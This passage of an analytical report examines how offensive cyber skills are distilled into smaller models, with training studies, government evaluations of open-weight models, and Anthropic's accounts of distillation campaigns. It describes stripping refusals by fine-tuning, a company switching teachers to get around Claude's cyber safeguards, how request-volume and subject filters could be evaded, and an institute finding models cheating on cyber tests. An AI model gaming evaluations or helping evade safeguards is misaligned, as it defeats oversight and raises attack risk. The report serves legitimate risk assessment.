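Some of the improvement came from better working habits, as it did in software repair. Training reduced the share of runs in which the model got stuck in a loop from 17.4% to 7.4% for the 32-billion-parameter model, and from 46.4% to 19.2% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Learning these habits depended on training runs that included mistakes and recoveries. When a single model wrote out whole runs in one pass, the runs were tidier and shorter, and students trained on them did worse than untrained ones. The smallest student's score on the secondary-school challenges fell from 41.8% to 25.3%, and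 it got stuck in loops far more often.

### CTF-Dojo: runs in working systems

*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses challenges that still run. The researchers took 658 challenges from 50 competitions, all from an archive of old challenges that Arizona State University maintains for teaching. Setting one up by hand can take an expert an hour, so they had DeepSeek-V3 write the set-up files instead. Of the 658 challenges, 650 worked in each of three separate builds.

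Two open-weight teachers, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder, attempted each challenge six times, for a total of about 7,900 attempts. They captured the flag 1,006 times and solved 274 different challenges. Removing duplicates and overlong runs and keeping at most two runs per challenge left 486 runs, or 6% of the attempts.

The teachers also had some human help. For 150 challenges, the researchers found a matching write-up, removed any flags from it and added it to the teacher's instructions. With the write-ups, Qwen3-Coder solved 32.5% of challenges, up from 23.9%, and DeepSeek-V3 solved 33.9%, up from 30.4%. The researchers then deleted the write-ups from the finished runs, so the student saw only the teacher's work.

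After training on the 486 runs, the 32-billion-parameter student scored 83.5% on the secondary-school challenges, 10.4% on the university ones and 17.5% on the professional ones. Its average rose from 22.0% to 31.9%. This 9.9-point gain is similar to the 13.6 points that SWE-Gym's 491 runs added on a different test. Zhuo and colleagues also trained students on smaller portions of the 486 runs, and the largest student's score rose almost in a straight line as the number of runs increased, with no sign of levelling off.

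*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) reports a gain of 11.6 points for CTF-Dojo, compared with 9.9 in the current version of the CTF-Dojo paper. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reports 13.1 points for Cyber-Zero, compared with 11.4 in the current version of the Cyber-Zero paper. The higher figures probably come from earlier versions.

### Simulated and verified runs compared

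CTF-Dojo trained its student on about a twentieth as many runs as Cyber-Zero did. The amount of work the teachers did differed much less, because CTF-Dojo discarded most of what its teachers produced.

| | Cyber-Zero | CTF-Dojo |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the runs | write-ups of 4,610 challenges | 658 working challenges |
| Teacher | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder |
| Attempts | 18,564 | about 7,900 |
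| Kept for training | 9,464 | 486 |
| Yield | 51% | 6% |
| Most requests the attempts could need | 1.49 million | 316,000 |
| Score, 32 billion parameters | 33.4% | 31.9% |
| Score, 14 billion | 29.1% | 25.7% |
| Score, 8 billion | 23.2% | 18.9% |

CTF-Dojo needed a little under half as many teacher attempts as Cyber-Zero, and probably around a fifth as many requests. The request figures assume that every attempt ran for the full 40 turns and that each simulated turn took two requests, one for the contestant and one for the computer. Someone counting only the finished datasets would conclude that checking runs against a real system cuts the data needed by 95%, but a provider watching requests would see a much smaller saving.

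The two largest students differ by five challenges out of 323, or 1.5 points. The standard error of a score near one-third on that many challenges is about 2.6 points, so the gap could easily be chance. The difference is clearer in the smaller students. CTF-Dojo's runs produced 87% of Cyber-Zero's improvement in the largest student but only 62% in the middle one and 57% in the smallest. Small students also needed more data in mathematics, probably for the same reason.

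The comparison changed several things at once. CTF-Dojo's challenges came from a different source, and its runs came from two teachers. Zhuo and colleagues found that a student scored 31.3% when trained on DeepSeek-V3's runs alone, 29.4% on Qwen3-Coder's alone, and 31.9% on both, so the second teacher explains little of the difference. The write-ups covered all of Cyber-Zero's challenges but only 23% of CTF-Dojo's. Cyber-Zero also had several runs of many challenges, while CTF-Dojo kept at most two of each. Neither project isolated the effect of verification, which would require training students on equal numbers of simulated and verified runs of the same challenges.

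Cyber-Zero's smaller experiments allow the closest comparison between simulated and verified runs. The researchers trained the 14-billion-parameter student on a tenth of the challenges, which should be roughly 950 simulated runs. It scored 58.2% on the secondary-school test, slightly below its 60.4% before any training. CTF-Dojo's 486 verified runs raised the same model to 71.4%. In another experiment, one simulated run per write-up, or about 3,150 runs, gave the student 5.7% on the university test, the same score as 486 verified runs. These results suggest that a verified run is worth several simulated ones, though perhaps not twenty. The ratio is very rough because the experiments used one size of student and the scores differ by a few challenges.

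CTF-Dojo counts a run as successful if the agent submits the right flag. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* points out that nobody examines how the agent found the flag before the run becomes training data. An agent that guessed the flag, or came across it in a file by accident, would pass. Cyber-Zero's check is weaker still, because the flag and all the evidence leading to it came from a model that had read the answer.

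Both teams tried to keep the test challenges out of training. Cyber-Zero excluded write-ups from every competition in the benchmarks, and CTF-Dojo removed three overlapping challenges. Neither step affects Qwen 3's pretraining data, and the benchmarks consist of public challenges up to 2024, many with public solutions. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* calls for a standard way of separating training from test challenges. As with SWE-bench, the improvement between versions of a student is more trustworthy than the absolute score.

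### Why the students caught up with their teacher

The 32-billion-parameter student scored three points higher than DeepSeek-V3 when trained on Cyber-Zero's runs and about a point and a half higher when trained on CTF-Dojo's. In software repair, students trained on thousands of runs usually stayed well behind their teachers.

Part of the explanation is that the teacher, DeepSeek-V3, was not very good. It solved 30.3% of the challenges and the untrained student solved 22.0%, so the student had only about eight percentage points to make up. DeepSeek-V3 had its largest lead on the professional challenges and kept a lead there, solving 11 while the trained student solved 7 in both projects.

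The write-ups probably account for some of the rest. In Cyber-Zero, the teacher received hints based on what human experts had done, so its recorded runs were better than its unaided work. The student solved 26 university challenges, while the teacher alone solved 12. Similarly, in CTF-Dojo, a student trained only on Qwen3-Coder's runs scored 29.4%, while Qwen3-Coder itself scored 24.5%. Training only on successful attempts may also have helped the student.

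A teacher's score is therefore a poor predictor of how well a student can do when the developer has another source of expertise. The developer may not need the best available teacher, and can sometimes use free published text in place of some of the teacher's expertise.

### No provider needed to see the requests

A developer can run both teachers on private machines, as with the open-weight teachers in software repair, so no provider can count the requests. CTF-Dojo's 316,000 possible requests are more than twice the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek, but they would not trigger an alarm set at that level.

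Zhuo and colleagues chose open-weight teachers partly because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output for distillation. They may have lost little by this choice. On the 658 training challenges, without write-ups, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 36.2% and DeepSeek-V3 solved 30.4%. At those rates, a closed teacher would have supplied successful runs for perhaps a fifth more challenges.

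A provider's alarm matters only when a closed model can do something that no downloadable model does nearly as well. In 2025, closed models had little such advantage on capture-the-flag challenges at this level. Their advantage may be larger now that they find flaws in real software at scale. Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers.

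### A student that had already learned to repair software

Cyber-Zero also tested whether learning to repair software first helps a student learn security, by training two of SWE-smith's students on the same 9,464 security runs.

| Student | Before security training | After |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith student, 7 billion parameters | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 10.8% | 16.8% |
| SWE-smith student, 32 billion | 12.7% | 26.3% |
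| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 23.2% | 27.9% |

The students already trained to repair software gained more than the ordinary Qwen 2.5 models, but only because they started lower. After training, each scored the same as or slightly below the ordinary model of its size, so learning software repair first neither made the security skill easier to learn nor kept them from learning it.

Repair training did lower the starting point. The Cyber-Zero paper calls the ordinary models Qwen2.5-Instruct, but the CTF-Dojo paper lists identical scores under Qwen2.5-Coder, the version that SWE-smith's students started from. If that label is right, repair training roughly halved the larger model's security score and wiped out the smaller one's. Zhuo and colleagues found that in its runs the smaller model often failed to follow the instructions, which they attribute to overfitting on repair work. They conclude that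 debugging skills do not carry over to security. The results also fit a narrower explanation, that the smaller student had learned one routine so thoroughly that it could not adopt another until it was retrained.

### Newer students and real software in 2026

Later projects have mostly replaced competition puzzles with flaws in real programs. *CyberForge* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites work that found that skill at puzzles transfers poorly to real code.

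*CVE-Factory* (2026) used the same student as the Amazon experiments, Qwen3-32B, but trained it on different data. The data came from more than 1,000 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws, with the vulnerable software rebuilt so that an agent could work on it. Students learned from 3,000 and then 4,000 runs. Students trained on the 4,000 security runs did better on every test than students trained on 4,000 runs of general command-line work, even on a general command-line test where the second group should have had the advantage. The security runs also improved unrelated debugging, whereas training on debugging had not improved the security skills of SWE-smith's students.

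*CyberFactory* (2026) also trains on disclosed flaws and checks the runs by executing them. Its student, OpenAegis, solves 58.1% of CyberGym, which tests whether agents can reproduce known flaws in real projects, with an hour for each problem. *CT0* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter student rose from 7.6% to 21.1% on Cybench's challenges, split into 171 smaller steps, after about 314 hours on one type of workstation chip. The company Alias Robotics produced both the model and the evaluation. Its version of Cybench allows only five turns and gives partial credit, so the score can't be compared with the 17.5% from 2025.

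Lbath and colleagues give the most detailed account of what changes with a stronger student. They planted security flaws in 80 real C and C++ projects. They kept a flaw only if a test input triggered it in the altered version but not in the original, and the project's own tests still passed. Of 16,172 attempts, 1,034 met this standard. Teacher models then repaired the flaws, and the successful repairs became the training set. Repairing flaws is a defensive skill, so these results do not show how well the students could attack software.

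The students were three sizes of Google's open-weight Gemma 4, and the test was SEC-bench, a set of 150 real flaws to repair.

| Student | Before training | Taught by Gemma 4 31B (880 runs) | Taught by GPT-5.4-mini (1,194 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, the smallest | 6.0% | 10.7% | 9.3% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 8.7% | 16.0% | 16.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 58.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |

GPT-5.4-mini itself scored 74.0%, so the largest student came within two problems of it. Unlike the models in SWE-Gym and SWE-smith, the student was already a capable agent before training, but it still gained almost 15 points from about 1,200 runs.

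Lbath and colleagues looked for the source of the gains by splitting each score into two parts:

score = c × qᵥ + (1 − c) × qᵤ

Here c is the share of problems on which the student edited the code and then checked its work. Its success rate was qᵥ on problems where it checked and qᵤ on problems where it did not. For the 12-billion-parameter student, c rose from 20.7% to 82.7% while qᵥ stayed flat, so it learned only to check its work. The 31-billion-parameter student already checked 92.7% of the time and improved mostly because qᵥ rose by 10 points. A strong student can therefore learn better repairs as well as better habits from a small set of runs, at least in a domain where its teacher is stronger.

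Training on too few runs also made the student worse. With 220 runs, the 12-billion-parameter student scored 3.6%, less than half its score before training. It reached 12.1% with 440 runs and 16.0% with 880, and was still improving. Cyber-Zero's 14-billion-parameter student also did slightly worse than its starting model after about 950 simulated runs, and CTF-Dojo's gained nothing from its first 100 verified runs. In security work, a very small set of runs may therefore do nothing or cause damage. For students of 12 to 14 billion parameters, the minimum needed for improvement is somewhere in the hundreds of runs.

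GPT-5.4-mini is a closed model, so OpenAI could have seen these requests. At 30 turns per run, the 1,194 kept runs would come to about 36,000 exchanges, plus the failed attempts. That is a quarter of the total that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek. Compared with students trained on the open-weight teacher's runs, those trained on GPT-5.4-mini's scored eight points higher at the largest size, less than one point higher at the middle size, and lower at the smallest. GPT-5.4-mini also supplied a third more runs. Only the developer with the strongest student had much reason to use a teacher whose owner could see the requests.

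## Whether the copied skill amounts to a dangerous one

The third premise holds only if a skill copied this way would help someone do serious harm. On competition challenges, the largest student models from Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo came close to a closed model from 2024, but these challenges are a poor guide to whether a model would help someone do that. Each one is a separate puzzle with a planted flaw, and the solver knows that an answer exists. Someone attacking a company has to work from one machine to the next for hours, and a failure at any point can end the attempt.

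### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulation of such an attack called The Last Ones. The model starts with access to an invented corporate network of about 20 machines and has to complete 32 steps in order, using no more than 100 million tokens. A human expert would need about 20 hours, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026).

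In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the simulation. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. By July, four closed models had finished it, and the two most reliable succeeded in 6 and 7 of their 10 attempts. That month AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 finished once in 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average. The strongest US models averaged 28.5 steps, and GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model until then, averaged 11. Moonshot had said it would release Kimi K3's weights by the end of July.

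The simulation is easier to attack than a real network because nobody is defending it, the model is not penalized for setting off security alerts, and the designers made sure that a route through it exists. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

People can do serious damage with models that would rarely finish the simulation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers attacks between December 2025 and August 2026 in which criminals and suspected state groups used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Mythos and Fable models. One group of criminals took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. In another breach, the attackers went from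 first access to bulk theft within hours. People chose the targets and reviewed what the models had taken, so the models did not have to work alone. For an attacker with some skill, a model therefore probably becomes dangerous before it can finish all 32 steps.

### Competition puzzles and working exploits

Skill at competition puzzles also differs from skill at exploiting flaws in real software. The US centre CAISI tested several models on both for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The puzzles were 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges from the Arizona State University platform that also supplied CTF-Dojo's training challenges. The real flaws came from ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model gets a vulnerable version of the engine and the patch that fixed it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Its score is the share of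 16 milestones it reaches across all the flaws, from triggering a crash to running its own code on the target.

| Model | Competition challenges solved | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 65.6% | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.5% | 40.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.4% | 38.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 39.3% | 21.4% |

GPT-5.5 did at least as well as Mythos Preview on the capture-the-flag challenges but scored 16 points lower on the exploits. GLM-5.2 solved 60% as many challenges as Mythos Preview, but its exploit score was 37% as high. A student that closes most of the gap to its teacher on capture-the-flag challenges may therefore still be far behind on exploits.

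The difference is larger at the top of the scale. In the later test of Kimi K3, the strongest US models ran their own code on the target for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 never did. Irregular, a company that also tests models' attack skills, got a similar result. In its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Kimi K3 kept track of long attacks much better than GLM-5.2 had, but it solved none of the tasks in the hardest set.

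Scores on all these tests may also be somewhat too high. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

### How far open-weight models trail

A copied skill adds to the danger only if it exceeds that of models anyone can already download. AISI estimated the gap between open and closed models by matching each new open-weight model to an earlier closed model that performed about as well, then counting the months between their releases.

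AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks as well as the simulated networks. The tasks cover skills such as finding flaws and breaking ciphers, and 8 of them usually require more than ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

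The simulated networks are weaker evidence than the short tasks because there are few of them. AISI did little to draw out the open-weight models' full abilities, so it may have underestimated them slightly. CAISI, using different tests, also found GLM-5.2 about as capable as Opus 4.6 at cyber tasks.

The estimate does not predict when open-weight models will catch up with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps AISI has recorded. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones about three months after Mythos Preview first did, but much less reliably. In July 2026, open-weight models were still behind on exploits that run the attacker's code.

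GLM-5.2 is also cheap and has few effective safeguards. AISI estimates that a full 100-million-token attempt costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Opus model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber questions but no exploit-development tasks. The non-profit SaferAI found that the model was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks and refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

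The Amazon and Monash students therefore added little danger by the standards of 2026. Someone who wanted an AI model's help with an attack would get far more from GLM-5.2 as released than from a 32-billion-parameter student trained on 486 runs. Distilling a security skill could matter most where closed models are still clearly ahead, as in building complete exploits. No security experiment so far has had a student or a teacher strong enough to show whether a small number of runs could teach that skill to a student as strong as Kimi K3.

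### OpenAI's worst-case test of its own model

In the closest published experiment, OpenAI tried to make a strong open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity before releasing it in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with expert staff and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, which is probably better than what most attackers would have.

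They first trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser to answer specialist questions, including ones about errors in laboratory procedures. For cyber security, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and tested it on professional ones it had not seen. They also tested it on OpenAI's five simulated networks, four rated easy and one medium.

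The main comparison was with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, "High" means giving novices real help towards making known biological threats. The team also compared the biology results with those of three open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

In biology, the trained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek-R1 with a browser. It was still worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures, although the team had made training data for that task. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the browser and to the model no longer refusing requests, so the training seems to have added little new knowledge of biology.

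The cyber training added even less. The score on professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and o3 did at least as well on every test. Neither model finished any of the simulated networks without hints. The trained model failed mostly for reasons that had little to do with security, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

For the study's distillation experiment, the team had a forerunner of o3 attempt some of the training challenges, then fine-tuned the student, gpt-oss-120b, on its successful runs. The student did not improve. They also had it rewrite the runs in its own words, in case the teacher's style was the obstacle, but that did not help either.

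CTF-Dojo's student, by contrast, improved after training on successful runs. The most likely reason for the difference is that gpt-oss-120b had already learned to work as an agent through extensive reinforcement learning, while CTF-Dojo's student had not. The other likely reason is that gpt-oss-120b's teacher, a forerunner of o3, may have had too small a lead to teach it much. Lbath and colleagues' largest student was also a capable agent already and still improved, but its teacher had started 16 points ahead. A teacher from 2026 would have a much larger lead over gpt-oss-120b, so the gpt-oss-120b result is weak evidence of what distillation from Mythos Preview would achieve.

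Wallace and colleagues list other reasons why they may have underestimated the risk. Their training sets were small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple scaffolds. Some harmful abilities may also depend on knowledge that the model never acquired. They had left some biology data out of pretraining, but the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose data had not been cut in this way.

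OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b but not the rival open-weight models it was compared with. This makes gpt-oss-120b look more dangerous next to them than it would in a like-for-like test, which supports OpenAI's conclusion that the release added little risk.

### An outside review and a successor in 2026

OpenAI asked several outside groups to comment on an early version of the method. One of them, METR (2025), a US non-profit that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR considered six of the 17 urgent and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of those.

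The sixth recommendation was that OpenAI publish clear criteria for deciding when a model reaches the High level. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them. This weakens the comparison with o3, which had already beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. The judgement that o3 was below High therefore depended largely on the fourth, a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures. Readers cannot tell how far below High o3 was, or how far gpt-oss-120b could exceed it without reaching High.

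METR's review had a narrow scope. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the model was wise. METR also did not consider the case where a company retrains the model heavily for legitimate purposes and then releases the result. METR wrote under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the text. METR says OpenAI's review of the text led to one material edit but did not change METR's conclusions.

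The US company Thinking Machines took a similar approach with its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling Small. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that an open-weight model's refusals are not a lasting safeguard, so Thinking Machines adversarially fine-tuned versions of the models before release. Outside testers also examined the models, with the research group FAR.AI covering biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks. Across the areas they tested, the testers found either no ability that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond existing open-weight models, or safeguards at least as strong as those models have.

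Both companies judged their models partly by comparison with those already available, and that baseline keeps rising. In August 2025 it was DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2, and by June 2026 it was GLM-5.2, which is about as good at cyber tasks as Opus 4.6. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each one added little. The same applies to distilled students. A student might add nothing beyond the best open-weight model of its day, but that model may have gained part of its own ability through distillation.

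### Dangerous skill from data on other subjects

The experiments so far assumed that a developer who wants a security skill collects security runs. Anthropic's September report suggests that this may not be necessary. Anthropic found in its own research that a model distilled from a frontier model can help people achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or cyber security "even when the harvested exchanges contain little about those subjects". It argues that distillation copies general reasoning, which improves performance on nearly every task, but not the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with misuse.

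Anthropic's report gives no data to support this claim. It does not identify the student model, the number of exchanges or the tests used. "Little" could mean a few percent of the exchanges or almost none, and "can help achieve" could mean anything from a slightly better test score to real help with a weapon. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in convincing governments that distillation is dangerous. The claim is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it or estimate the size of the effect.

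Some published experiments suggest that training a model on one skill can improve it at others. LIMO's student, for example, got better at science after training on mathematics. A student that knows a good deal of biology might improve similarly, although answering science questions is very different from producing a weapon. Wallace and colleagues also recognise that fine-tuning for harmless purposes can produce dangerous skills.

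The evidence from security is less favourable, since SWE-smith's student models did worse than ordinary models on capture-the-flag challenges. But they were trained only on software repairs, which is very different from learning general reasoning from a frontier model.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the subject of the data matters a great deal. Kimi K3 does well on general benchmarks but poorly on exploits. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused its developer, Moonshot, of distilling Claude. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about attacks, so if the accusation is true, Moonshot would have collected plenty of Claude's programming and agent work but few of its exploits. The Decoder thinks this could explain the uneven results.

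This is conjecture, and GLM-5.2 does not fit the pattern. Its maker, Zhipu, is also among the companies Anthropic accuses. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about level with a four-month-old closed model in cyber security, but with a six-month-old one overall. If missing cyber data had held it back, its cyber skills should have been further behind than its other abilities. Zhipu may have obtained security data elsewhere, and nobody outside these companies knows what their models learned from.

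If Anthropic is right, a provider cannot rely on the subject of requests to find dangerous distillation. A filter for exploits or pathogens would let through a large collection of reasoning, coding and agent runs, even though a model trained on it could become more capable in both areas. Counting only the exchanges about a dangerous subject would also underestimate how much relevant data a developer had taken.

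A few hundred runs were enough in the earlier experiments, but those runs showed the student the skill itself. A developer using general reasoning data might need much more of it to transfer the same skill, and that much data could set off an alarm based on volume. A project would escape both a subject filter and a volume alarm only if a small amount of general data were enough to produce a dangerous skill.

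In its report, Anthropic says its research found significant gains in agent work, coding, data analysis and reasoning from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it makes no such claim about dangerous skills. The campaigns ranged from about 400,000 exchanges to more than 151 million, and Anthropic does not say which of them it means. If it means the smallest, the claim would cover projects not much larger than the software repair experiments, but if it means the largest, a developer might still need tens of millions of exchanges.

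## The distillation campaigns reported against US laboratories in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic published three sets of figures on Chinese companies that it accuses of distilling Claude, in the February post, a June letter to two US senators and the September report. These figures are the most detailed counts available of what large campaigns collected. Claude is not sold in China, and the companies reached it mostly through resellers and networks of fraudulent accounts.

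### Anthropic's counts by company

The table combines counts from Anthropic's February post and September report. Every count is a minimum. Each daily average is the count divided by the length of the period.

| Company | Published | Period | Exchanges | Average per day | Skills targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | not given | 150,000 | – | reasoning on varied tasks, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions |
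| Moonshot | February | not given | 3.4 million | – | agent work, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | February | not given | 13 million | – | agentic coding, tool use |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days, March–April | 400,000 | 20,000 | conversations and coding sessions |
| Alibaba | September | May–July | 151 million | 1.6 million | reasoning, agent work, software engineering, long tasks |
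| Moonshot | September | May–July | 23 million | 250,000 | reasoning |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days, July | 12.1 million | 860,000 | reasoning |
| Zhipu | September | 17 days, June–July | 3.4 million | 200,000 | reasoning, cyber security |

The five September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, 80% of them from Alibaba. The February total was about 16.5 million, but without dates for those campaigns, the totals don't show whether the companies were sending more each day by the summer. DeepSeek's count rose from 150,000 to 12.1 million in two weeks. Either the company had greatly expanded its campaign, or Anthropic had traced only a small part of the earlier traffic.

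Nearly all the campaigns targeted reasoning, coding and agent work, which are much broader than the single skills in the experiments. For example, SWE-smith's student learned to repair Python, while Alibaba's targets ranged from general software engineering to work on operating-system kernels. DeepSeek's February campaign had two narrower parts, the grading and the politically sensitive questions, but Anthropic doesn't count them separately.

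The companies also wanted the newest teacher model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

### How the June figure for Alibaba overlaps

In the June letter, Anthropic told the senators that operators linked to Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to a Reuters story on Euronext's website. The September count of 151 million covers May to July, so the two counts overlap from 1 May to 5 June and adding them would count some exchanges twice. If the traffic was steady, about 23 million exchanges are in both counts, and the total from 22 April to the end of July is about 157 million.

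The reported pace also rose after 5 June. The letter's figure averages 640,000 exchanges a day. Even if all 28.8 million took place after 1 May, another 122 million must have followed in the eight weeks after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day. That rate is plausible, since Anthropic puts the peak at nearly 3 million a day. Alibaba may have more than tripled its traffic, or Anthropic may have linked more existing traffic to Alibaba after it wrote the letter.

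The account numbers are harder to reconcile. The letter mentions almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. The September report describes two main groups of accounts, one with nearly 5,000 and the other of unstated size.

### What the companies used the exchanges for

The counts in the software and mathematics experiments cover requests that produced training data. Anthropic's counts include other kinds of work, and the mix differs between companies.

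Zhipu used Claude to clean up reasoning the company had already collected. Anthropic attributes more than 3 million exchanges to Zhipu over ten days in June, most of them for cleaning, and counted 770,609 in one cleaning process. Zhipu's 3.4 million exchanges may therefore have produced far fewer than 3.4 million training examples. Zhipu also used Claude to grade answers, filter data, and write tasks with solutions and tests.

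Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period, roughly an eighth of its average ten-day traffic. Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Xiaomi saved conversations between its customers and its own models, then ran them through Claude to make training data. Customer data covers whatever customers asked about, so it is poorly suited to distilling one chosen skill, though most of this data came from people writing software.

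Alibaba used Claude's written-out reasoning to fine-tune its Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models. It also used Claude to help build its training systems and research new model designs. Anthropic describes this second use as separate from distillation, and it is unclear whether the 151 million includes it.

The counts can also be too low. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, trained on records of other people's exchanges with Claude that it had bought from data vendors. It also accuses MiniMax of running a resale service through a shell company to gather such records. It gives no number of exchanges for either company. Each of those exchanges would have looked to Anthropic like an ordinary customer's request, and a single record could be sold to several companies.

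### Zhipu's attempt to copy cyber skills

Zhipu, known as Z.ai outside China, ran the only reported campaign aimed specifically at a dangerous skill. Anthropic says it took place in the run-up to Zhipu's release of GLM-5.3. Zhipu's researchers turned public datasets of known software flaws into capture-the-flag challenges. They needed a strong model to solve the challenges so that they could train on its solutions.

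Zhipu's employees first tried Fable, the most capable Claude model open to the general public. Fable has stronger cyber security safeguards than other Claude models, and these made the results worse until Zhipu gave up on it. According to Anthropic, the employees then switched to two other models specifically because they judged their safeguards to be weaker. One, the main teacher, was the top model of another leading US laboratory, which Anthropic does not name. The other, Claude Opus 4.6, mostly graded the first model's answers.

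CTF-Dojo used much the same method with open-weight teachers. Zhipu's own models were already among the best open-weight models, so it had little to gain from a teacher it could download. It had to use a closed model, whose owner could see the requests.

Anthropic does not report how many challenges Zhipu built, how many attempts the teacher made, how many of those attempts Zhipu kept, or whether the 3.4 million exchanges include the cyber work. CTF-Dojo needed at most 316,000 requests, which is less than two days of Zhipu's average traffic. A project of that size would have been hard to spot from Zhipu's total alone.

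The other laboratory would have received most of the requests for solutions, while Anthropic received mainly grading requests. Neither company's count would therefore cover the whole project, which matters for alarms based on volume.

There is no public evidence on whether the campaign worked. GLM-5.2 had already matched a four-month-old closed model on cyber tasks, but the campaign seems to have come too late to explain that result. A fair test would compare GLM-5.3 with its predecessor on exploits, where the closed models' lead was largest.

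The account of Fable's safeguards comes from Anthropic, which built them, and no outsider has confirmed why Zhipu switched. Anthropic also admits that Zhipu found another Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, easier to use. If the account is right, the safeguards protected Fable, but Zhipu could still pursue the same skill elsewhere. Moonshot seems to have made a similar move. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, relays a Reuters report that Moonshot started distilling Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out.

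### DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as agent runs

The runs in SWE-Gym averaged about 19 requests each. At that length, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February report would make about 7,900 runs, somewhat more than the 6,048 that Pan and colleagues recorded. About 640 of those runs would succeed at SWE-Gym's yield of 8%, or about 2,200 at the 28% that SWE-smith kept.

This conversion gives only a sense of scale, because DeepSeek was not collecting software repairs. Grading an answer or rewording a political question usually takes a single exchange, so a large part of the 150,000 exchanges may not have come from agent runs. Run length also varies widely. Shen and colleagues assumed 35 requests per run, which would reduce the estimate from 7,900 runs to about 4,300. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how many of the exchanges it kept.

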